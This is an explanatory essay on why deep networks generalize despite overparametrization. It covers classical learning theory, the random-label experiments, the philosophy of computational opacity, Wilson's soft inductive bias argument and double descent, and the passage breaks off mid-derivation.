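# Is Deep Learning Mysterious in Principle?

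## How networks are trained and what classical theory expected

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits very large mathematical functions, called deep neural networks, to data. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) dates the first artificial neuron to 1943 and the first trained network with several layers to 1958. Only in the 2010s did networks become the dominant method for image recognition and beat the best human player at Go. They later predicted how proteins fold, and today's large language models are also networks.

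Many researchers find this success mysterious. A network often has far more adjustable numbers than it has examples to fit, and according to the statistics in most textbooks, such a model should predict badly. Whether this is a real mystery depends on how training sets those numbers and what the older theory actually predicted.

### Fitting a network to 50,000 pictures

Researchers often use the CIFAR-10 collection to train and test programs that name the object in a small photograph. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer represents it as a list of 3,072 numbers, with a label such as "dog" or "airplane".

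A network turns such a list into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It does this in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the function's graph were a straight line, all the layers together could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

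Berner and colleagues draw a toy network with three inputs, a layer of four neurons, a layer of six, and one output. The first layer needs 3 × 4 weights and 4 constants, the next 4 × 6 and 6, and the last 6 × 1 and 1, which makes 53 parameters. An image classifier is a larger network of the same kind, though it usually applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained such a classifier with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, or about 33 parameters for every training picture. A model with more parameters than training examples is called overparametrized.

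The parameters start out random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. Practitioners use a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves that number unchanged and so gives no guidance on how to adjust the weight. They convert the ten scores into probabilities and take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is 2.3 if all ten classes are equally likely, about 0.1 if the correct class has probability 0.9, and 4.6 if it has probability 0.01. The training loss is the average over all 50,000 pictures.

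Gradient descent then lowers it. The gradient is a list that records, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Each step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size, also called the learning rate. Suppose there were only one parameter and the loss were (θ − 3)². Starting from θ = 0, the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. For a network, the backpropagation algorithm computes all 1.6 million slopes efficiently. To save time, each step normally uses a small random batch of pictures instead of all 50,000, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

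If the loss is bowl-shaped, theorems guarantee that this procedure gets close to the bottom. A network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and Berner and colleagues point out that the procedure can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one. In practice it still works very well. For example, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained labelled all 50,000 of its training pictures correctly.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the four parts of the training process as the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, and stresses that all of them can be observed. An experimenter can record every weight and gradient at every step. The paper attributes the difficulty of understanding training to how intricately the parts interact.

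The training error is the share of training pictures that the finished classifier gets wrong, which here is zero. The test error is the share it gets wrong among the 10,000 pictures not used in training. For this network it was 14.25%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Generalization means accurate prediction on data that a model was not trained on, and a low test error is the usual evidence for it. (Some authors use "generalization error" for the gap between test error and training error, which equals the test error when the training error is zero.) This definition assumes that the new data come from the same process as the training data, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) state explicitly in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. A low error on CIFAR-10's test pictures is therefore evidence only about further pictures of that kind.

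### Overfitting and the textbook advice

A classical statistician would have worried about a model that fit its training data perfectly, and fitting polynomials to a few points shows why. Berner and colleagues took 20 points from a cubic curve, added a little random noise to each, and fitted polynomials of every degree up to 40, repeating the experiment ten times. Test error was lowest at degree 3, the true degree, and rose at higher degrees. Around degree 20, a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points, so it can pass through all of them, noise included, but between them it swings far from the cubic.

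This is called overfitting. The model follows the training data more closely than the underlying pattern warrants, so it fits the noise as well. The word usually also implies that the predictions suffer. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) usefully limits "overfitting" to the overly close fit and treats whether it harms prediction as a separate question.

Statisticians explain the fall and rise of test error by the bias-variance trade-off. Imagine drawing many fresh sets of 20 points and fitting the same type of polynomial to each. Bias is the distance between the average of all those fits and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual fits scatter around their average. For squared error the two add up:

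expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise term is the part no model could predict. A straight line cannot fit a cubic however many samples one draws, so its bias is high, but its variance is low because the lines fitted to different samples look much alike. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit the cubic, but it also fits the noise in each sample, so two samples can produce very different curves. As a model becomes more flexible, its bias falls and its variance tends to rise. Test error plotted against flexibility is therefore U-shaped, and the modeller looks for the level of flexibility where it is lowest.

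One way to avoid overfitting is to choose a small model. Another is regularization, which keeps the large model but changes the training to favour simpler solutions. Ridge regression, a standard method, adds a penalty to the loss: a constant α times the sum of the squared coefficients. With α set at just 0.001, Berner and colleagues curbed overfitting in their high-degree polynomials on the same kind of data. In networks, the same penalty is called weight decay. Another common method is to train on randomly cropped versions of the images. Using both, Zhang and colleagues raised their classifier's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

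Classical statistics allowed large models. Bartlett and colleagues describe the classical approach as a rich model combined with regularization, which allows complexity where the data call for it. The warning was against fitting large models without regularization until no training error remained. (A ridge penalty normally accepts some training error in return for smaller coefficients.) A well-known textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Wilson (2025) quotes this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* as an example of the conventional view, and Bartlett and colleagues report that most classical texts contain some version of it. The CIFAR-10 classifier is an exception, because even with weight decay and cropping switched off, it had zero training error and still named almost 86% of new pictures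 correctly.

### What a whole class of models could fit

The rule of thumb had a mathematical basis in statistical learning theory, which centres on the problem of selection. If somebody fixes a model before looking at any data, then by the law of large numbers its error rate on 50,000 random pictures will be close to its true error rate. A trained model's error rate on its training pictures can be far lower than its true error rate, because training selected the model for doing well on those pictures. Similarly, if 1,024 people each write down a guess at ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh correctly.

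The classical remedy is to bound the largest gap between training error and true error across all the models training could return, meaning every setting of the parameters. If that gap is small, any model that training picks will have a training error close to its true error. How large the gap can be depends on how rich the class of models is, and theorists developed several ways to measure that richness.

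A class of models shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking each point plus or minus, some model in the class reproduces all the marks. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, the models could be straight lines in a plane, each marking one side plus and the other minus. Lines can reproduce all eight markings of three points at the corners of a triangle. But no line can separate the corners of a square when one diagonal pair is plus and the other is minus. Every other arrangement of four points also has a marking that no line can reproduce, so the VC dimension of this class is 3.

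Unlike shattering, which is all or nothing, Rademacher complexity measures the degree to which a class of models can fit random marks. Suppose a fair coin toss marks each data point plus or minus. The model in the class that agrees best with the marks gets a score equal to its share of agreements minus its share of disagreements. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this score over all possible tosses. A class with a single model has a complexity of about 0, since a fixed model agrees with random marks half the time on average. A class that can reproduce any marking has a complexity of 1. Lines can reproduce 14 of the 16 markings of a square's four corners, scoring 1 on each. On the other two, the best line matches three corners out of four and scores ½. The average is 15/16, or about 0.94.

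Both quantities give bounds on the gap between a model's training error and its true error. With high probability, no model in the class has a gap larger than a constant times √(VC dimension ÷ number of examples). Bartlett and colleagues give a theorem showing that the expected worst gap lies between roughly half the Rademacher complexity and twice it, so Rademacher complexity tracks the worst gap closely.

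For a large network, though, they guarantee nothing. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow about as fast as the number of parameters times the number of layers. Leave out the layers and the constant, put in 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 pictures, and the formula still gives √33, or about 5.7. An error rate can never exceed 1 in any case. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. (The theorem is for problems with two classes, but having ten does not rescue it.)

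Both quantities are limited because they describe what some model in the class could fit, regardless of which model training picks or whether the real labels follow a pattern. If a million erratic functions that gradient descent would never reach were added to the class, both measures might go up, but the trained classifier would make the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the size of a model family from its effective capacity, the size of the part that the training procedure can reach, which might be much smaller. Wilson objects that measures of this type penalize the whole space of possible models, and so encourage people to rule models out when it would be enough to prefer some over others.

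For some years this looked like a problem theorists could fix. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, the VC results taken at face value implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless outside its training data, yet by the mid-2010s networks with tens of millions were solving image problems on which other methods had made little progress. The essay's author, then an undergraduate entering the field, remembers people being cautiously optimistic in early 2016 that somebody would find the sense in which trained networks are simple, perhaps in their small weights or the few steps needed to train them, and that useful bounds would follow.

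### The dispute

Zhang and colleagues undercut that hope in 2016 by showing that the same networks could also fit random labels, and they concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization. They added the word "still" to the title when they republished the paper in 2021. Wilson replies that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He grants that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, but argues that other bounds, some also decades old, cover the case, and that simple linear models produce the same supposedly strange behaviour. Simon and colleagues want a theory of the training process itself, which they call learning mechanics and believe is already emerging. They could be right about training whether Wilson or Zhang's group is right about generalization.

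## What "mysterious" can mean

Someone who calls deep learning mysterious could be making any of four claims. Each claim requires different evidence, and a person can accept some and reject others without contradiction.

The boldest claim is that networks contradict accepted theory about generalization. No experiment can contradict a theorem whose assumptions hold, and the VC bound for Zhang and colleagues' classifier was vacuous, so no test error could have violated it. The classifier did contradict the textbook warning against zero training error. Whether that counts against accepted theory depends on whether the theory ever consisted only of that warning, and Wilson denies that it did.

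A more modest claim is that nobody today can explain what networks do. This can mean that nobody can explain why they predict well on new data, what training will produce, or how a trained network computes its answer. Simon and colleagues make the claim about generalization and training, where they think networks do better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. They also expect the claim to stop being true.

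Another claim is that nobody can follow a trained network's computation. This is about how the network operates, and a good theory of generalization would not address it. A proof that networks of a certain kind must predict well would not help a doctor understand why a network labelled a particular scan as cancer. Conversely, anyone with a calculator can follow the toy network with 53 parameters, but that doesn't explain why large networks generalize.

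Finally, one might claim that no human could ever follow the computation. Only this claim would make deep learning mysterious in principle, since the others could all be true now but no longer true in ten years. It is mostly about how a trained network operates, but a similar claim about training is that nobody could ever tell what a training run will produce without carrying it out.

### Degrees of opacity

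Philosophers of science use the term "opacity" to discuss what people can and cannot follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything "epistemically relevant" about it, which roughly means everything that matters for judging its results. If the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this, the process is essentially opaque to that person.

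Opacity in this sense can change over time, so a program may be opaque to a new employee in January but not in June. It also depends on what counts as relevant, and Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. A process is opaque to anyone who lacks even one relevant piece of knowledge about it, so a pocket calculator is probably opaque to most people who use one.

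In 2019 Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, added a third level and wrote out all three in logical notation. In words:

- A process is opaque to X at time t if there is some relevant fact about it that X does not know at t.
- It is essentially opaque to X if, at every time t, there is some relevant fact about it that X does not know.
- It is fundamentally opaque if, for every X and every time t, there is some relevant fact about it that X does not know.

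The order of the words matters here. Something is missing at every moment, but it need not always be the same thing. A person who reads a very long program, and forgets the early lines while reading the later ones, is in this position even though no single line is too hard. (The notation also replaces Humphreys's "impossible" with "at every time". Taken literally, that would make a program essentially opaque just because nobody ever bothers to read it, so it is safer to keep the "cannot" in mind.)

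At the fundamental level, X need not be human. Boge and Grünke's test is Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with practically unlimited powers of calculation. The demon could work through any program, because a program is a list of explicit instructions. It could also work through a trained network and every step of its training, so none of these is fundamentally opaque. The claim that no human could ever follow a network is therefore a claim of essential opacity, and it is as much about humans as about networks.

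Boge and Grünke trace this opacity, which is relative to human limits, to two sources. The first is complexity. The simulation software of ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN's particle collider, has about a million lines of code, which a compiler turns into perhaps a hundred million machine instructions. Its many developers also repeatedly had to choose between rival physical models. The second source is the method of tuning. Scientists tune a simulation themselves, but an algorithm tunes a network. It may make tens of thousands of passes through the data, and the final weights contain no record of the steps it took.

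Still, they conclude that every level of opacity also occurs without AI. Richard Feynman privately admitted that he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs justifying his diagrams. After ATLAS physicists installed a new innermost detector layer in 2014, they had to use particle collisions to work out exactly where its material was, down to individual capacitors. Physics even has a candidate for fundamental opacity, because in Bohmian versions of quantum theory, particles have exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

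In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* (2025), Boge repeats this verdict but concedes that handing the learning over to a machine makes the method itself opaque. Boge replies that opaque methods are not new either, because even the makers of measuring instruments typically understand only up to a point how their products work in detail. This shows that this kind of opacity is old, but there may still be more of it than before. Boge also thinks networks add something different, namely uncertainty about what information they have extracted from the data.

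This resembles what Boge and Grünke earlier called model-opacity, the one type they suspect may be fundamental. Suppose a network picks out an unexpected signal in particle data. A complete record of its arithmetic would not explain the physics behind the signal, and nobody knows a procedure that would. But this is ignorance about nature, which scientists had long before computers. Johann Balmer found a formula for a series of spectral lines in 1885, and physicists could not explain it until the early quantum theory.

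### The algorithm, the code and the run

"Nobody understands it" is also vague about what nobody understands. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages should compute, but nobody found the coding errors until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results. On a balloon-borne telescope, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data even when the algorithm and the code are faultless.

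With networks one has to apply the distinction twice, because there is the algorithm that does the training and there is the procedure that comes out of it. The training algorithm is no secret. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to write their own version of backpropagation. (This does not settle what training will produce. Knowing the rule for one step is a long way from knowing where 100,000 steps lead.)

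The trained network is less transparent. Creel observes that someone with its weights and an image could trace each neuron's response and so predict the label, at least for smaller networks. They would still not know why the network gets the image right or how much each neuron contributed. People can inspect the arithmetic, but they lack the algorithm, meaning a statement of the rule by which the network turns images into labels.

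### An argument for mystery in principle

Could that statement be permanently out of human reach? The best argument that it is has three premises:

1. People can survey only so many steps.
2. A trained network's computation has billions of steps, and no short description of it is accurate.
3. To understand a computation, a person must either survey its steps or have a short, accurate description of it.

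If all three premises are true, it follows that nobody can understand a trained network's computation, so the argument depends on whether they are true. It helps to test them on other things with a great many parts: a gas in a box, a giant lookup table, a random forest and a long computer simulation.

There is a limit to the size of network a person can survey, but it is higher than the number of paths through a network suggests. Boge and Grünke discuss a network with five hidden layers of 300 neurons each, which physicists trained to spot signs of new particles in simulated collisions. They put the number of paths through those layers on the order of a trillion (300⁵ is 2.4 trillion). But a person could work layer by layer instead of tracing each path, which would take 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that is 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.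 At the same pace, it would take more than 30,000 years to work through one word from a language model that uses 100 billion parameters for every word it produces.

So premise 1 does apply to large networks, but it also applies to much older methods. A random forest makes predictions by pooling the votes of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes such models as intelligible in their parts even though nobody can take in the whole. With 500 trees and 20 questions per tree, a single prediction involves 10,000 questions, which a person could answer in a few days. But 20 questions can divide the possible inputs into as many as a million groups, and each tree divides them differently, so nobody can survey the whole forest. The same is true of long simulations. Creel notes that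 checking some programs by hand would take longer than a human life. If deep learning is specially mysterious, it must be for some reason other than this limit on what people can survey.

Premise 2 makes two claims, and the gas shows that they are separate. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and following them all is hopeless. Yet one line describes their joint effect very accurately:

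pressure × volume = number of molecules × a constant × temperature

A process with a huge number of steps may therefore still have a short description. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. Even a complete survey might not bring understanding without a suitable description.

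Simon and colleagues hope to do for training what statistical mechanics did for gases: predict summary quantities while ignoring the individual parts. This seems reasonable when the quantity of interest is an average, such as test error. The comparison is weaker for the operation of a trained network. The gas law works because it does not matter which molecule is where. Swapping the velocities of two molecules leaves the pressure the same, but shuffling all the weights in a trained classifier would make its answers little better than guesses. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

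The lookup table raises a problem for premise 3. A table that lists every possible CIFAR-10 image with a label beside it would need 256³⁰⁷² rows, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Nobody could build it, but using it would only require finding the image's row and reading the label. If the labels follow no pattern, the table's contents have no short description, yet there is nothing puzzling about how it works. "Understanding a computation" can mean knowing how it arrives at its answers or having a summary of what the answers are. Premise 3 is plausible if understanding means having a summary, but someone who knows to find the row and read the label already knows everything about how the table works.

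The table also shows that a description is "short" only relative to some standard. A network with 1.6 million parameters labels every one of those 10⁷³⁹⁸ images, so it is a very compact description of a table of that size, but it is still not compact enough for a person to grasp.

Simulations also cast doubt on premise 3. Physicists at ATLAS have not surveyed their software step by step and have no short description of it, but they do have a long, well-organized one. About 70,000 lines of comments accompany the 250,000 lines of code specific to the ATLAS simulations, automatic tests run daily, and each part of the code derives from a physical model. Boge and Grünke argue that physicists gain a fair amount of insight this way. A defender of the argument can amend premise 3 to allow for long descriptions with understandable parts, but must then claim in premise 2 that networks lack those too.

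Other simulations are less orderly. Climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory, and Creel counts these as an obstacle to knowing what algorithm the model carries out. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that current simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque, although they use no machine learning.

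The argument's remaining claim is that a trained network has no description of any kind that people could use. An example from Duede and Davey isolates this claim. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines), and a computer took over a month to check that four colours suffice for each. No human has checked those steps by hand, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the computer was doing because they had written the procedure. Now suppose somebody trains a neural network to recognize four-colourable graphs, and it never makes a mistake in testing. It might approve all 1,834 graphs within a minute, and nobody could say how it had judged any of them. Both computations are too long to survey, but only Appel and Haken's has a description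 that people can use.

Nobody has yet found such a description for the neural network, and whether one exists is an empirical question. Training may or may not have arrived at a rule with parts that people can recognize, and researchers have already found some recognizable mechanisms inside large models. One good description would refute premise 2 for the network it described. Establishing the premise would be much harder, because failing to find a description does not prove that there is none. Mathematics offers little help, since no general procedure can find an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. For now, the argument supports only the conclusion that if some network has no description people could use, no human will understand its computation as a whole. It gives no reason to think that all networks lack such a description.

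### Complexity or opacity?

Simon and colleagues would object to the word "opacity" here. They say the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because experimenters can record everything that happens in training.

The machine can save each step of a training run, so they have a point against Boge and Grünke, who wrote that nobody could simply check the records because the machine takes its steps without a researcher's guidance. At four bytes per parameter, one snapshot of Zhang and colleagues' classifier takes up 6.6 megabytes, so snapshots of 100,000 steps would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

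The reply does not answer Humphreys, because opacity in his sense depends on what a person knows, and a person does not know a fact merely because it is stored on a disk. Boge and Grünke list complexity as one of the causes of opacity. To that extent, the two sides are using the same word for both hidden machinery and machinery that is too complex to take in.

The reply is about more than word choice, because premise 2 is empirical and networks are easy to experiment on. A researcher can change one weight, rerun the network on the same input and compare the results as often as necessary, which nobody can do with a brain. Complete access does not guarantee that a usable description exists, but it makes researchers more likely to find one if it does.

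### An earlier quarrel about simulation

Philosophers had a similar argument in 2009 about whether computer simulation called for a new philosophy of science. Some had said it did, but Frigg and Reiss answered in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that it raised "few if any new philosophical problems". They gave the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. One can solve its equation of motion with pen and paper when the hinge is locked, but needs a computer when the hinge is free. They argued that the model relates to the world in the same way in both cases, because the symbols for the angle and the momentum mean the same. If a mathematician found an exact solution for the free hinge, that would only be an advance in mathematics.

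Humphreys disagreed, because an exact solution would remove the opacity between the model and its results. He thought Frigg and Reiss had overlooked a new development, that scientists now depended on calculations no person or group could check. Earlier philosophy of science had assumed that humans do the science. Simulation made humans less central, and they had to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

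The two sides largely agreed about how simulations work. They disagreed about whether having too many steps to check is a new philosophical problem or a bigger version of an old one, and no experiment could settle that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026), the wider debate went back and forth for most of a quarter century between treating simulations as models and treating them as something closer to experiments. Some philosophers now prefer to treat them as instruments.

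Frigg and Reiss accepted that simulations raise a new difficulty for scientific models, though philosophers knew the general problem well. This concession may be the most useful result of the exchange. When a model solved by hand fails to fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, barring a slip in the algebra. A simulation can also fail because of the computer's approximations, and it can be hard to tell whether they or the assumptions are at fault. Even a success may be due to two errors that cancel out.

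That difficulty is worse for neural networks. People wrote a simulation's assumptions and its method of approximation, so they can at least examine each one. In deep learning, people wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote the rule that the trained network follows.

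## Why a model that can fit noise may still predict well

### Training on random labels

When trained on the correct labels, the classifier named almost 86% of new pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues also trained it, with the same settings, on random labels. They gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so a dog might be labeled "ship". Such labels contain no information about how to label a new picture, and the researchers expected training to stall or at least slow down a lot. Instead, the network matched all 50,000 random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. It labeled 9.78% of the test pictures correctly, about the same as guessing.

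Three other networks behaved similarly. The table shows results without random cropping or weight decay. Inception is the classifier described earlier. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives every number from the previous layer.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
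| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

All four models can memorize noise almost perfectly, yet their accuracy on real pictures ranges from about 50% to 86%. Size does not explain the difference, since the largest model is one of the two least accurate.

Networks still fitted the training set when random pixels replaced the pictures. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.20% of random labels without being tuned for the task. Regularization did not reliably prevent memorizing. The ImageNet network still matched 91.18% of random labels with weight decay and dropout, another standard method, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network also did not need regularization to predict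 well. When trained on true labels, it classified 59.80% of new photographs correctly without any regularization and 77.84% with all of it, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

They also gave each label some chance of being replaced by a random one. At every level of corruption, the network fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. Test error rose steadily with the corruption and reached 90% only when all the labels were random. So the network could memorize many wrong labels and still learn the pattern in the rest.

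### The case for rethinking generalization

Zhang and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks that predict well on real data can also fit random labels.
2. If a class of models can fit random labels, measures of its capacity to fit noise give no useful guarantee about its predictions.
3. The theory of generalization rests on such measures.
4. So the theory does not explain why networks generalize, and needs rethinking.

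The experiment shows that networks can fit noise. This makes Rademacher complexity uninformative almost by definition, because a class that fits all random labels gets the highest possible score, which makes the bound vacuous. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can change the trained model, also fails because it ignores the labels and so cannot distinguish real labels from random ones.

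Bartlett and colleagues extend the point to measures based on the size of the weights. A bound that depends on how complex the fitted model is, but not on where new inputs fall, must also hold when the new inputs are the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. A model that fitted the old labels exactly will repeat their noise, so its error on the fresh labels exceeds the best possible error by the full amount of the noise. The bound therefore can't fall below the noise level, however much data there is. Without noise, this problem disappears, and classical theory shows that the simplest model that fits the data will approach zero error as the amount of data grows, provided the true rule is in the class.

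Wilson rejects the third premise. The older bounds that Wilson prefers depend on which solutions are likely or compact, so they do not penalize a model merely for being able to fit noise. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes, supports Wilson's view. It notes that researchers in the 1990s already used models with infinitely many features and controlled their complexity through the size of the weights.

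Strictly, benign overfitting means fitting the training data perfectly, noise included, while still predicting well on new data. Wilson uses the term more loosely, for a model that can fit noise but predicts well on structured data. The random-label experiment shows only that a model can fit noise. The experiment with partly corrupted labels is closer to the strict sense, but it is hard to say how benign the result was. Corrupting half the labels also leaves the network with fewer correct ones, so memorizing may not cause all of the extra error. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines the term as a model continuing to fit every label as the number of examples grows, while its error approaches the best achievable, which no single experiment could show.

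### A polynomial with 151 coefficients

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of order 150, which has a coefficient w_j for each power x^j from 0 to 150. Fitted to a few dozen points without further guidance, it could do almost anything between them. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1

In the experiment γ is 2, so a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x, 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰ and about 10⁴⁵ if it is on x¹⁵⁰. Misfit is weighted heavily enough that the curve must go through the points if it can, but among the curves that do, the penalty is lower for those that rely on low powers. Wilson fitted this model to data from two smooth functions, sin(x)cos(x²) and x + cos(πx), and to pure noise. The model described both functions reasonably well and fitted the noise perfectly.

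A squared penalty can be smaller when several coefficients are used instead of one, so Wilson is not quite right that the model will set every coefficient above x to zero if the data lie on a straight line. For the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the line y = x has a penalty of 2. But a curve with coefficients ¾ on x, 3/16 on x³, 3/64 on x⁵ and so on also passes through all three points, and its penalty is only 1.5. At x = 0.75 it gives 0.65, where the line gives 0.75. The error shrinks quickly with more data. With two more points from the line, at x = −0.5 and 0.5, the curve with the smallest penalty gives 0.752 at x = 0.75.

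The choice of preference matters a great deal. With γ = 1, which penalizes all powers equally, the curve through the original three points with the smallest penalty has equal coefficients on all 75 odd powers. Its value at x = 0.75 is 0.02. Wilson makes a related complaint about a standard textbook by Christopher Bishop, in which Bayesian model comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson considers this result an artifact of treating all orders alike.

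Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions but rules none out. Allowing only polynomials of order 2 would be a hard restriction. To compare the two approaches, Wilson fitted a polynomial of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with a penalty on each term that grew with its order. Each was fitted to three kinds of data, using training sets of 10 to 100 points and 100 repetitions at each size. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others throughout. A low-order polynomial does well when data are scarce or the true relationship is simple, but it can never learn a more complicated one.

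### Noisy pictures without a neural network

The polynomial was fitted to patterns and noise in separate datasets. To show that a simpler model can also handle a dataset containing both, Wilson uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before fitting, the version used here assigns higher probability to smooth functions than to jagged ones. Fitting it to data discards functions that disagree with the training labels and averages over the rest. Its prediction for a new picture is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how close the pictures are to one another, pixel by pixel. This Gaussian process is mathematically equivalent to a model with infinitely many parameters.

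Wilson and Pavel Izmailov fitted such a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 in 2020 and altered more and more of the labels. It fitted the training labels every time, and its accuracy on new pictures was reasonable but fell steadily, as the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network had. They also calculated the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before seeing them. The marginal likelihood fell as they altered more labels, both for the Gaussian process and for a neural network. It therefore meets a requirement that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 for any good measure of generalization, that it give different results for real and randomized data.

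Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in 2016. They made a kernel model, a close relative of the Gaussian process, fit every CIFAR-10 training label exactly by solving a set of linear equations. Its test error was 46%. The error fell to 17% when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters. Adding a ridge penalty lowered it to 15%, close to their trained network's 14.25%.

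Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit all their training data and still predict new cases. However, on raw pixels the kernel model did about as badly as the fully connected networks, and most of its improvement came from a better representation of the images.

Overparametrized models were not new either. Wilson quotes a 1995 remark by David MacKay, a physicist who worked on Bayesian methods, that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points.

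### Double descent in least squares

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named it in 2019 and showed it in random forests, linear models and small networks. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues studied it in deep networks in 2020. But Wilson traces the curve back to at least a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper's group with the first theoretical result. Robert Duin was later the first to show similar curves on real data.

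Linear regression is enough to produce it. The model predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a weight and adding up the results. Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a list y, and an exact fit means Xw = y. If there are fewer features than data points, an exact fit is usually impossible, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

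w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

If there are more features than data points, infinitely many lists of weights fit exactly. The usual choice is the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ y

Wilson's paper discusses models with more features than data points, but it prints the formula for models with fewer. The error doesn't affect the argument, but the printed formula can't be calculated in that case because it requires inverting XᵀX. For example, with one data point that has features (1, 2) and label 5, XᵀX has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it has no inverse. The correct formula inverts XXᵀ instead, which here is the number 5, and gives w = (1, 2).

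A single data point also shows why noise does less damage when there are many features. If noise adds an amount e to the label, the weights in the smallest solution change to fit it, and the squares of these changes sum to e² divided by the sum of the squared features. With one feature that happens to be near zero, the change is very large. With 100 features of size about 1, the divisor is about 100, so the change is small. It is also spread over many weights, and the effects of these changes on a new input mostly cancel out.

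For 100 data points, let every feature be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1), and let the noise have variance 1. The error due to noise is then

d/(99 − d) for d below 99, and 100/(d − 101) for d above 101

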